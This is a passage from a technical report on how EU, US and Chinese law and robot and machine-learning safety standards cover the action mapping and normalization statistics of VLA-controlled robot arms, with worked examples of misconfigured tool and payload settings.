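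Even the broad reading would cover only some mapping errors. A reversed sign could move the arm out of its permitted space, but a gripper that misses a cup is usually still well within that space. An assessor could argue, though, that hitting the table instead is not part of the defined task.

Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, is new. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption. This can include normalization statistics, which could be corrupted accidentally if someone copies the wrong file. The statistics are critical if the manufacturer's risk assessment assumes that the arm follows a certain path, but a manufacturer that relies entirely on safety-rated limits can argue that they don't affect compliance.

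The same section requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software or its configuration. This clause probably fits the example best, because unnorm_key is a configuration setting. It covers changes whether or not they are legitimate, so it includes an honest mistake by the integrator. But the machine only has to record the change and doesn't have to check that the new value is right, so the record would help an investigator after an accident but do little to prevent one.

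Section 1.2.1 also contains two narrower, more detailed logging duties. The machine must be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also keep data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. Ordinary action-mapping software is neither safety software nor a safety system, so a manufacturer could log everything these two rules require without recording which statistics the robot used.

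Changing the statistics could also count as a "substantial modification", which would make the integrator legally responsible as a manufacturer for the part of the machine that the change affects. The definition includes digital changes, but it has three conditions:

1. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
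3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Loading the wrong statistics could easily meet the second condition but would often fail the third, because the obvious fix is to load the right file, which needs neither a new guard nor a stronger frame. It may also fail the first if the manual tells users how to load new models. A change can therefore send the arm in the wrong direction without being a substantial modification.

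Third-party assessment wouldn't usually catch the error either. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories for which an outside body must assess conformity. Two involve machine learning, but only where a self-evolving system ensures a safety function. If a learned camera system detects people and stops the robot, it may need an outside assessment. If the learned model only controls where the gripper goes, and conventional scanners and speed limits protect people, the manufacturer can normally assess the machine itself.

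This is a defensible way to use scarce assessors, who can concentrate on the systems that protect people. It also means that no outsider has to review the action mapping of a typical VLA-controlled arm before the arm goes into service.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets further requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These requirements were due to apply directly to AI in machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

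The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The full high-risk requirements apply to products under Section A laws, while only the few provisions named in Article 2(2) of the AI Act apply to products under Section B laws. According to the online commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the legislators made the change because applying both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act to the same machine could lead to overlaps.

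The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by a law. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* quotes the amendment, under which these acts "shall apply by 2 August 2028". IBF's summary gives this date as the deadline for publishing the acts, but the quoted text is stricter because it requires them to apply by then.

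The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. The documentation and logging requirements could be useful for action mappings, depending on how the Commission words them.

People disagree about how much protection the change removes. The online commentary describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Each description is accurate for a different period. The law obliges the Commission to restore the requirements through delegated acts, but until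 those apply, a robot maker has only the Machinery Regulation's existing text to follow.

Until the Commission cites suitable standards under the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk system that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to conform with the Regulation's requirements for such systems. Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Their objection is fair, because a manufacturer can decline to use a voluntary standard.

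For action mappings, a bigger problem is determining which systems count as high-risk. The new requirements will cover AI systems that are a safety component of a machine, or are themselves a product under the Machinery Regulation. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act counted these systems as high-risk only if the product also needed third-party assessment. A VLA model that moves an arm while separate devices protect people isn't obviously a safety component. An assessor could argue that the whole robot is an AI product, but an ordinary industrial robot doesn't need third-party assessment.

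The Omnibus also doesn't extend third-party assessment to such robots. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a high-risk AI system doesn't by itself trigger third-party assessment where the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the Machinery Regulation as now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The 2028 rules may change little for AI that performs other functions.

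### Employers and injured people in the EU

Machinery law mostly concerns manufacturers, but employers also have duties. The EU's directive on work equipment (2009/104/EC) requires employers to have a competent person inspect equipment after installation and before first use if its safety depends on how it is installed. Equipment that could deteriorate dangerously also needs special inspections after events that may have made it unsafe, such as modification work.

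The 2009 directive comes closer than most of the Machinery Regulation to requiring a check of the robot before use. An inspector who knew about action mappings could include them in that check. But the directive doesn't mention learned models, so an inspector who tested only the emergency stop and the gate would probably think the inspection was complete.

Liability law may give companies a stronger reason to check. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software as a product. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence. If it doesn't, they must presume the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. A company that cannot show which normalization statistics a robot was using may therefore have a weak defense. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied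 outside a commercial activity, which could exclude some research models, but a company that builds one into a commercial robot can still be liable for the robot.

### The United States: voluntary standards and workplace law

The US has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. A company can legally sell an industrial robot there that doesn't follow R15.06, but customers often require compliance in their contracts.

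Workplace law applies once employees work near the robot. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no rule specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and disconnecting power during maintenance, and on the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. This clause requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

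To use the clause, OSHA must prove four things: that a hazard existed in the workplace, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. Voluntary standards can help prove the second and fourth. If R15.06 describes a hazard and a protective measure, an employer will struggle to argue that nobody knew about either.

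OSHA would find it harder to make a case about a wrong action mapping. R15.06 adopts the text of ISO 10218, and Part 1 of that standard has no heading for the output of a learned model. OSHA would have to show in some other way that the hazard is recognised, for example with the employer's own incident reports or published warnings like Hugging Face's about old recordings. It could more easily argue that unexpected robot movement in general is a recognised hazard, and that the employer should have protected workers from it whatever the cause. This argument leads to better guards or speed limits, and only indirectly to a check of the mapping.

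The general duty clause also covers only employers and their employees. It places no duty on a company that publishes a model with the wrong statistics, or on the maker of a home robot. Someone injured by such a product would normally sue under state product liability law, where voluntary standards can again serve as evidence. For consumer products, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can also seek a recall. All of these laws are usually enforced only after a robot has hurt someone or someone has reported a danger.

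### China's draft guideline

China is planning a system of standards for humanoid robots. In August 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft guideline and opened it for comment from 25 August to 23 September. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry wants at least 100 key standards by 2028, and more than 200 companies promoting and implementing them.

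According to Xinhua, the draft describes an urgent need for common standards on terminology, interfaces, and testing and evaluation. "Interface" could mean many things here, such as the bolt pattern that attaches a hand to an arm, a power connector, a network protocol or the format of a motion command. Xinhua gives no details about control interfaces in that report or in its Chinese-language one, *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (Zhou, 2026).

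Zhou does list the six areas that the standards would cover:

- common foundations
- brain-like and intelligent computing
- limbs and components
- whole machines and systems
- applications
- safety and ethics

An action mapping could fall into several of these areas. The model's output belongs with computing, the joint's zero position with limbs and components, and the conversion between them perhaps with whole machines and systems. If separate groups write the standards for each area, they could define the output and the zero position carefully but leave the conversion to the integrator. Responsibility is already divided roughly this way.

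According to Xinhua and Zhou, the ministry also wants a common way to grade what humanoids can do, a unique identifier for each robot, and requirements for operating ability in industrial settings. An identifier could help investigators if the maker linked it to a record of the robot's software and settings, but neither report mentions such a link.

The guideline is a plan for writing standards, so it would not bind robot makers directly. Its effect will depend on the standards that follow. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones, which companies have to follow only if a law, a contract or their own public declaration commits them to do so.

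### The Singapore and ASTM white paper

The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) makes the most direct call for interface standards, though it has no legal force. ASTM International, a US-based standards body, and Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, published it in June 2026. It grew partly out of a July 2025 workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. It identifies five gaps in the standards for AI-controlled robots, including interoperability, meaning how well systems from different suppliers work together.

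Three of the proposals on interoperability sound as if they were about action mappings:

| Problem in the white paper | What it proposes |
|---|---|
| Programming interfaces and the meaning of messages differ between vendors and sites | Shared interface definitions |
| Nobody can verify a vendor's claim that a product is "interoperable" | Conformance concepts and testable criteria |
| A robot's behaviour doesn't transfer cleanly from one site to another | Stable abstractions between autonomy and hardware |

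The last proposal, a stable abstraction between autonomy and hardware, comes closest. It would let the same model control different arms without a new conversion for each one, but someone would have to define what each number in a command means. A conformance test could then send a known command and measure the movement.

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore don't take these steps. Their paper doesn't mention units, scaling, reference frames, normalization or how a model's output maps to a joint. Most of its examples concern robots that exchange messages with other robots, fleet management software, lifts and doors. Singapore already has a national standard for robots that use lifts and doors, SS 713, and a test site where companies can try it out. Robots therefore have a standard way to request a lift to the fourth floor, but the paper describes no standard way for a model to command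 an arm to move 20 mm.

The white paper also criticizes ISO 10218:2025, saying it is aimed mainly at pre-programmed robots and doesn't account for VLA systems that "continually update and learn post-deployment". The point about pre-programmed robots is reasonable, but most current VLA models don't learn continually, since their weights stay fixed until someone retrains them. Focusing on continual learning could also draw attention away from the simpler problem of changed configuration files.

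Some of the paper's safety proposals would help with that problem, though they have a different purpose. They include validation after every update, audit trails, and "black box" recorders that run throughout a robot's life. If a standard defined "update" to include normalization statistics and controller settings, an integrator would have to test the robot again after changing either. If the definition covered only new weights, the integrator in the unnorm_key example would not have to retest.

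The white paper is not a reliable source for EU dates. It gives August 2026 as the date the AI Act becomes fully applicable, but the Omnibus has since changed the timetable. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

ASTM set up a new committee on AI in manufacturing, F50, in June 2026 to develop test methods and standards that address the gaps. Its early discussions with Singapore will probably focus on datasets, not interfaces. China is leading work at ISO on a standard for humanoid robot datasets, ISO/WD 26264-1, which is still a working draft. Datasets may be a good place to start, because normalization statistics come from them. A standard that required every recording to state the unit, reference frame and control mode of its actions would give integrators much of the information they now have to guess.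 The white paper's data proposals deal mainly with ownership, privacy and provenance.

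## What robot safety standards require for tool, load and safety settings

Robot safety standards directly regulate the few values in the action interface that safety functions also use: the tool centre point, the payload (the mass of the tool and whatever it holds), and the limits on speed, force and space. An integrator who enters the wrong tool length has probably breached a clause about that setting, but loading the wrong normalization statistics probably breaches no such clause, even if the arm ends up further off course.

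ISO sells the full text of its standards but lets anyone read the contents lists, and usually the foreword, introduction and scope, for free. A clause title shows that a topic has requirements of its own, but not what they are or how strict. For several clauses below, the title is most of what ISO has made public.

### Clauses for the robot maker

The clause titles for ISO 10218-1, the part for robot makers, come from its European edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025). *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, from KAN, a German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, adds a little about two of the clauses.

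| Clause | Title | What other public text adds |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.14 | Tool centre point (TCP) setting | KAN confirms specific requirements on adjusting the TCP |
| 5.1.15 | Payload setting | KAN mentions safety settings that depend on the load |
| 5.1.16 | Cybersecurity | The foreword limits this to what affects industrial robot safety |
| 5.1.17 | Robot class | The foreword links Classes I and II to functional safety requirements |
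| 5.3.5 | Parameterization of safety functions | ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, which ISO 10218-1 cites as binding references, contain a procedure |
| 6 and Annex G | Verification and validation | Annex G is guidance, not a requirement |
| 7.5.6 | Commissioning and programming | Nothing beyond its place in the instruction handbook |
| 7.5.14 | Change or addition of component parts | Nothing beyond its place in the instruction handbook |

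The page numbers roughly show how long each clause is. The clauses on payload, cybersecurity and robot class all start on page 18, and the next group starts on page 19, so each can be only a few paragraphs long. The parameterization clause shares page 26 with parts of two others. None of these clauses is long enough to include a detailed procedure, which makes the two standards on safety control systems especially important.

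The 2025 edition introduces robot classes, which determine functional safety requirements, according to its foreword. Annex E sets out a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. Class II has no such annex, which suggests that Class I is for weaker robots that can do less harm. A force limit that comes from an arm's construction holds whatever commands the action mapping sends, while one that comes from a setting depends on that setting being correct.

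Clause 6, on verification and validation, fits on page 38, and the detail is in the 19 pages of Annex G. In ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for robot systems in an industrial environment — Part 1* (2020), an early draft, the corresponding annex was normative, meaning that a robot maker had to follow it. Annex G is informative in the published edition, so an assessor can't reject a robot just because its maker used a method that isn't in the annex, but robot makers still have to verify and validate their designs.

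Annex G covers "the design and risk reduction measures" in clause 5. Clause 5 has no heading for a model's output or its conversion into commands, so Annex G is unlikely to contain a check for either.

The last two clauses in the table specify what the robot maker must put in the instruction handbook. They help an integrator understand how the robot interprets commands, but they don't require anyone to document the unit or reference frame of a VLA model's outputs. ISO 10218-1 doesn't require this of the model's developer, because the developer isn't the robot maker.

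The title of clause 7.5.14 refers to "component parts", which more naturally means hardware, such as a replacement motor or an extra axis, than a new checkpoint or a new set of statistics. An assessor could argue that the clause covers those too, but the title alone is weak support for that reading.

The TCP and payload clauses also have limited legal weight in the European edition, which includes a table matching its clauses to the Machinery Directive's requirements. For the safety and reliability of control systems, the table lists all of clause 5.3, which includes parameterization, but neither the TCP clause nor the payload clause. The table covers those two only through broad references to clause 5 or clause 5.1 as a whole.

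### Clauses for the integrator

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) repeats the headings for integrators: TCP setting (5.2.14), payload setting (5.2.15), cybersecurity (5.2.16) and parameterization of safety functions (5.5.5). The repetition makes sense because a robot maker can provide a place to enter the tool's length and mass, but usually doesn't know which gripper the integrator will attach.

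Unlike Part 1, the final draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2024) has a separate heading, 6.3.2, for "safety function parameter settings" in its clause on verification and validation. The heading implies that an integrator has to check the values entered as well as whether the safety function works. The draft also has a clause on commissioning robot applications (5.15.1) and a 97-page annex on means of verification and validation, which is longer than the 72 pages of requirements in clauses 4 to 7.

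ISO's draft *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 2* (2026) covers building an already validated component into a larger safety system. The integrator doesn't have to repeat the component's internal checks, but must validate whatever affects its connection to the rest of the system. In the draft's example, a safety PLC (an industrial computer that runs safety functions) may arrive already validated, but the integrator still has to validate the parameters of its inputs after installing it.

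The same reasoning fits a VLA model, because tests of a checkpoint don't cover the settings that connect it to a particular arm. The draft applies only to safety-related parts of control systems, though, so an integrator can use its reasoning for an action mapping but can't cite the draft as a requirement.

ISO is also writing guidance on how to use Part 2. The guidance, *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems — Part 3* (2026), was still a committee draft in 2026. It will be a technical report, so it will explain requirements but not add any. It could still be useful, for example by citing a learned model as something an integrator has to consider in a risk assessment.

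### A tool setting that is wrong by 0.3 m

The tool center point (TCP) setting has its own clause because a speed monitor usually calculates the TCP's speed instead of measuring it directly. It uses the measured joint speeds, the arm's dimensions and the tool length in its settings.

Suppose one joint turns at 0.5 radians per second while the others stay still. The settings put the TCP 0.5 m from the joint's axis, but someone has fitted a longer gripper whose tip is 0.8 m away. The speed of a point is the turning rate multiplied by its distance from the axis:

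speed that the monitor calculates = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 m/s

speed of the real tip = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 m/s

With a limit of 0.25 m/s, the monitor would let this motion continue, although the tip is moving at 0.40 m/s, 60% faster than the limit. This would happen without any fault in the safety function, even if its sensors, processor and stop circuit all met performance level d.

The ratio is the same at every speed for this joint and pose. *Safety Function Settings*, from the robot maker Doosan Robotics' manual, describes a zone for places where the arm could crush someone's hand against an obstacle. The robot limits TCP speed there to 200 mm/s or less. With the tool error above, the real tip could reach 320 mm/s.

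Rotation can hide the error completely. If the arm turns its tool about the configured TCP, that point doesn't move, so a monitor that checks only the TCP reads zero speed. The real tip, 0.3 m away, moves at 0.15 m/s when the tool turns at 0.5 radians per second.

An incorrect TCP also makes position limits inaccurate. If the arm points straight at a zone boundary and stops when the configured TCP reaches it, the real tip is already 0.3 m past it. A controller can reduce this error by also checking the tool's shape, provided that the shape has been entered correctly. Doosan Robotics uses the tool shape for space limits and to prevent the arm from colliding with itself, and the tool weight as a basis for control and safety functions. An integrator who changes the gripper may therefore have to update the TCP, weight and shape separately.

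A wrong payload setting can distort force limits. If the setting is 1 kg and the real payload is 3 kg, an arm that estimates contact force from its motor torques treats the missing 2 kg as a downward pull of about 20 N. When the gripper presses down on someone's hand with 100 N, the hand pushes back up with 100 N, and the controller calculates a contact force of only about 80 N. The controller also compensates for too little gravity, so the arm sags, which changes how it carries out the model's commands.

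### When the right safety setting breaks the mapping

The TCP setting can be used for both speed monitoring and motion control, and a value that is right for one can be wrong for the other. Suppose a model outputs positions for the flange, the plate at the end of the arm where the gripper is attached, because its training data recorded flange positions. An integrator correctly sets the TCP at the fingertips for speed monitoring. If the controller also uses that setting for motion, it moves the fingertips to where the flange should go, and the flange stops short by the length of the gripper.

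The integrator set the TCP as a safety clause could reasonably require, but this created an error in the action mapping. Changing the TCP back would fix the task but make the speed monitor wrong again. Some controllers avoid this conflict by keeping separate tool settings for motion and safety. Otherwise, the integrator has to convert the model's outputs from flange positions to fingertip positions before they reach the controller. Both solutions require knowing which point the training data referred to.

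### How to change a safety setting

ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 both contain a procedure called "software-based manual parameterization". An example of its use is a technician changing a robot's speed limit from a laptop. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 1* (2023) gives the headings in clause 6.3: influences on safety-related parameters, requirements, verification of the parameterization tool, and documentation. These follow the approach of the 2015 edition, which set out the procedure in a single clause. In outline, it works like this:

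1. An authorised person opens the setting in a dedicated software tool from the supplier, which blocks unauthorised changes, for example with a password.
2. The person enters a value, and the tool checks that it is within the permitted range.
3. The tool sends the value to the safety controller with protection against corruption, such as a checksum, so that the controller can reject a damaged or incomplete transfer.
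4. The controller sends back the value it has stored. The person compares it with the intended value and confirms it.
5. The person records the settings, the date and who made the change.

Someone also has to verify the tool, because a fault could make it display one value and send another. The fourth step therefore uses the value stored in the controller, not the one still on the technician's screen.

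In IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2024), clause 6.7 of IEC 62061 has almost the same headings. According to IEC, the two standards use different methods but aim for the same risk reduction. The second edition of IEC 62061 expanded its parameterization requirements, and ZVEI, a German industry association, describes them as more clearly defined. IEC 62061 also has separate clauses on modifications and on configuration management, which means keeping track of which versions belong together.

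An assessor should check which edition of IEC 62061 applies. ISO 10218-1 cites the 2021 edition, and because the reference is dated, only that edition applies. Amendments that IEC published in 2024 don't automatically become part of the robot standard.

According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, the latest version of the ISO procedure gives more information about influences that can lead to wrong parameters and more detailed requirements for documenting the process.

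In an OpenVLA installation, by contrast, anyone who can edit the deployment program can change unnorm_key. The software doesn't show the physical range that the selected statistics imply, ask for confirmation or record who made the change. A team could add all of these steps in a few days, since the procedure in ISO 13849-1 can also be used for values that aren't safety settings.

Even for the settings it covers, the procedure wouldn't catch every mistake, because confirmation shows only that the controller has stored the value the technician meant to enter. If the gripper tip is at 0.8 m but the technician believes it is at 0.5 m, the tool sends 0.5, the controller returns 0.5, and the technician confirms it. Only measuring the gripper or the moving tip would reveal the error. This may be why Part 2 has a separate heading for verifying and validating safety settings.

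### Security levels

Restricting changes to authorised persons raises the question of how strong the protection has to be. Industrial security standards express this in security levels. The IEC 62443 series, the main set of standards for the security of industrial control systems, uses four:

| Level | Protects against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
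| 3 | Deliberate attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specialist skills |
| 4 | Deliberate attacks with sophisticated means, extensive resources and specialist skills |

The publicly available text of ISO 10218 doesn't assign a level to changes in safety settings, so an assessor needs the full cybersecurity and parameterization clauses in Parts 1 and 2. The standards that ISO 10218 builds on leave most of cybersecurity to other documents. DGUV notes that ISO 13849-1 doesn't cover IT security, although it points out that security can affect safety functions. IEC 62061 has a clause on security but leaves specific measures to IEC TS 63074.

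A robot that runs a VLA model may need more protection than a conventional one because its integrator often connects the robot controller to a computer that may also download models and software from the internet. A sensible precaution is to let this computer send motion commands but prevent it from changing safety settings. A corrupted download could then still make the arm move badly but couldn't raise the speed limit.

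Even security level 4 wouldn't prevent the errors in Tai's experiments, because security levels describe how hard it is for an unauthorised person to change a setting. They don't stop an authorised engineer from selecting the wrong statistics by mistake.

### Where the procedure ends

According to DGUV, the ISO 13849-1 procedure covers manual, software-based parameterization by authorised persons. It doesn't cover small hardware switches on a circuit board, automated parameterization, or direct control of a machine by an operator, such as a driver controlling the speed of a forklift.

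A VLA model's output is more like the driver's control of the forklift in DGUV's example than a technician's change to a speed limit. Each output specifies the arm's next movement, whereas a parameter stays in place until someone changes it. The driver is human, but it would be odd to treat the same kind of command as a parameter just because a neural network produced it.

Normalization statistics are more like parameters, since they stay the same from one action to the next. But in most installations the procedure doesn't cover them, because they aren't safety-related parameters. Software also often loads them without anyone entering a value, as LeRobot's sample code does.

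When software changes a safety setting automatically, the manual procedure may no longer cover it. For example, a deployment program might change the payload setting each time the model picks up an object. This setting affects force limits, but nobody enters or confirms the value. The integrator would then have to justify the program another way, probably as safety-related software under clause 7 of ISO 13849-1. According to DGUV, the introduction to clause 7 says the clause contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. The ordinary requirements would still apply, but they are better suited to a program whose logic a reviewer can read than to a network with billions of weights.

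According to its introduction, ISO 13849-1 covers only the safety-related part of a control system. DGUV lists what a designer now has to specify for each safety function, including the triggering event, the response time, the operating modes and the interfaces with the machine's control system. The last item comes closest to the action interface. It could cover, for example, how a protective stop interrupts a chunk of actions, but it wouldn't require anyone to specify what an action of 0.5 means.

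### Could a learned model count as a task program?

An integrator might find a better argument in the definitions. The 2020 draft of ISO 10218-1 distinguishes a control program, which the robot maker supplies and users don't normally change, from a task program, which an integrator or user writes for a specific job. The draft includes using algorithms with sensor data among the ways to create a task program. A VLA model uses an algorithm to choose motions from camera images, so using one arguably counts as creating a task program.

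If so, two provisions are relevant. The foreword to the final draft of Part 2 counts the task program as part of the robot application, along with the workpieces and supporting machinery. The integrator has to assess the risks of the whole application, and ISO's introduction says that no list could include every significant hazard. An integrator who knows that wrong statistics can send the arm off course therefore has good reason to assess that risk, even though no heading mentions the statistics.

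The second is the 2020 draft's definition of "program verification" as running a task program to confirm the robot's path and how well the process works. Program verification can include the whole path of the TCP, and it applies to both new applications and edits of existing ones. This would check the action mapping, because a reversed sign or a wrong scale would show up in the path.

But the definition fits a written program much better than a learned model. One run can confirm a written program because it normally follows the same path every time, whereas a VLA model's path depends on what the camera sees and can differ on the next run. Most of Tai's replays still succeeded with a quarter of the full error in the statistics, so a technician who tested the task once with that error could easily have seen it succeed.

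The draft is also from 2020, and ISO may have changed these definitions before publishing the standard. A definition creates no requirement by itself and matters only where a clause uses the term.

Both parts of ISO 10218:2025 have a heading for "single-point-of-control", which the 2020 draft defines as ensuring that only one source can start the robot's motion and that no other source can override it. An integrator has to decide, for example, whether the model's computer or the handheld control unit is in charge. This requirement doesn't affect how the controller interprets the numbers it receives from the model's computer.

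### Coverage of each interface field

ISO deliberately left some subjects out of ISO 10218-1, most clearly reference frames. According to its introduction, other standards cover coordinate systems and axis motions. ISO 9787 covers these subjects, but it isn't among the binding references in ISO 10218-1, so a robot can meet the safety standard without its maker following ISO 9787.

Leaving out most other fields also seems reasonable, because safety engineers try to keep safety functions small and separate from ordinary software so that they can check them thoroughly. If the safety of a robot cell depended on every scaling value in a VLA model's configuration, every retraining would require new safety work. A well-chosen speed limit protects people from many wrong mappings without anyone having to list them.

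This approach protects people only from what the safety functions monitor. It also depends on the integrator recognising, during the risk assessment, that the arm might not follow its intended path. An integrator who assumes that a tested model will move the arm as it did in testing may choose limits that are too loose.

In the table below, "required" means that a clause title names the field or the kind of setting it belongs to. "Reached indirectly" means that a requirement about something else depends on the field. "Not mentioned" means that the clause titles and public text of ISO 10218, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 contain no requirement for the field.

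| Interface field | Coverage | Clause or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool centre point | Required | ISO 10218-1, 5.1.14; ISO 10218-2, 5.2.14 |
| Payload | Required | ISO 10218-1, 5.1.15; ISO 10218-2, 5.2.15 |
| Safety-rated limits on speed, force and space | Required | ISO 10218-1, 5.3.5; ISO 10218-2, 5.5.5; procedure in ISO 13849-1, 6.3, or IEC 62061, 6.7 |
| Reference frame for safety zones | Reached indirectly | A zone is in the wrong place if its frame is wrong |
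| Joint zero positions in the robot controller | Reached indirectly | Position monitoring depends on them |
| Stiffness and damping | Reached indirectly | They affect contact forces, which integrators validate where people and robots share a space |
| Gripper range and direction | Reached indirectly | ISO 10218-2, 5.9, covers risks from grippers and other tools, with no heading for command values |
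| Version of the model and its software | Reached indirectly, at most | ISO 10218-1, 7.5.14, if software counts as a component part |
| Order of the numbers in the model's output | Not mentioned | No clause on model outputs |
| Normalization statistics | Not mentioned | Not a safety-related parameter in most installations |
| Units and controller scale | Not mentioned | No clause on converting outputs into commands |
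| Joint signs and zero positions in the training data | Not mentioned | No clause on training data |
| Reference frame of the model's commands | Not mentioned | ISO 10218-1 leaves coordinate systems to other standards |
| Absolute or relative commands | Not mentioned | Clauses on operating modes concern manual and automatic operation |
| Command rate and actions executed per prediction | Not mentioned | Safety functions have response times, but ordinary commands have no matching clause |

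## What machine-learning assurance standards require

Robot safety standards focus on the machine and have no heading for a learned model's output. Machine-learning assurance standards focus on the model itself. AMLAS and SACE, two methods from the University of York, come closest to covering how a model's output is converted into motor commands. Both require tests of the integrated system, but neither specifically mentions the conversion.

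Three questions show how far each document reaches:

- Does it assure the model alone, or the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and converts its outputs?
- Does it name units, scaling or output interfaces?
- Does it require a check in the deployed system?

If the assured item ends at a VLA model's raw output, it excludes the normalization statistics, and the model can pass every test while the robot moves the wrong distance.

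### Functional safety documents for AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called TR 5469, covers the use of AI inside a safety function, the use of conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. A VLA-controlled arm with an ordinary safety-rated speed limit is an example of the second case.

TR 5469 also sorts AI by how much it can affect a safety function. One level is for AI that isn't part of the function but can affect it indirectly, and another is for AI that designers have separated well enough to have no effect. An action mapping can determine which of these levels applies. Suppose an arm normally trips its speed limit once a month, but a controller scale of 0.2 m instead of 0.05 m makes it trip several times a day. The speed limit works as before, but each additional trip is another chance for it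 to fail.

TR 5469 offers guidance, not mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. India adopted the identical text as a national standard in June 2024 (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have more force because Part 1 contains requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, these cover processes, methods and architectures, among other things, for the same three uses of AI. Users have to combine Part 1 with the functional safety standards that apply to their product. For a robot, those standards include ISO 13849-1, which has no specific requirements for AI software.

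Part 2 is guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 gives examples of application. Its ISO/IEC entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so the text can still change. Anyone who wants to cite Part 1 in a contract should first confirm that ISO has published it.

According to BSI, the new series keeps the scope of TR 5469 and includes specific details on machine learning. An action mapping would normally come under the part of that scope that covers using conventional functions to keep an AI-controlled system safe. That part focuses more on functions such as the speed limit or the scanner than on whether the AI's commands are right. The published scope doesn't mention units or output interfaces, but scope statements rarely go into such detail, so an assessor needs to read the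 clauses themselves.

### Road vehicles, autonomous products and management systems

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It has a clause on requirements for conformity and another on how AI fits into vehicle safety engineering, including how to apply ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. Its scope includes unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by systematic errors in AI elements. A wrong scaling value is a systematic error because it distorts every command in the same way. Whether the value is part of an "AI element" depends on where the developer draws the element's boundary.

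ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the specification or performance of a function isn't good enough. A camera that can't see a pedestrian in low sun is a typical case. For an action mapping, whether ISO 21448 or ISO 26262 applies could depend on what was specified, even if the vehicle behaves the same way. If the specification calls for a scale of 0.05 m and the installation uses 0.2 m, the installation has a fault, which ISO 26262 covers. If nobody specified a scale, the specification is inadequate, which is closer to ISO 21448.

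Neither standard applies to a factory arm, though an integrator can borrow their methods. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, has a wider scope. It requires a safety case for the whole product, which includes the conversion software. An assessor using it should check the clauses on machine learning, control and actuation for requirements that cover the mapping.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages its AI work, and a certificate applies to that management system, not to a particular robot. The standard's reference controls include verification and validation, deployment, and event logs, but a company can omit a control if it justifies doing so. A certified integrator with a sound procedure for deploying models may still load the wrong statistics on one arm.

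### Standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. The Commission's request covers ten subjects, including risk management, datasets, logging, accuracy, robustness and quality management. Output interfaces are not a separate subject, so a requirement on action mappings would have to appear under one of the ten. It would fit best under accuracy, if the standard measures the accuracy of the command sent to the robot instead of the model's raw output.

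The Act itself comes closer than this list. As adopted in 2024, its Annex IV requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to describe how the system interacts with external hardware and software, where applicable, and to give the versions of relevant software. A careful manufacturer would describe the action mapping there. But an accurate description of the intended mapping doesn't prove that the installed one matches it.

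The delegated acts for machinery, due by August 2028, must reflect these documentation rules. The acts would be more useful for robots if they required documentation of the unit, scale and reference frame of each output.

### AMLAS and its deployment stage

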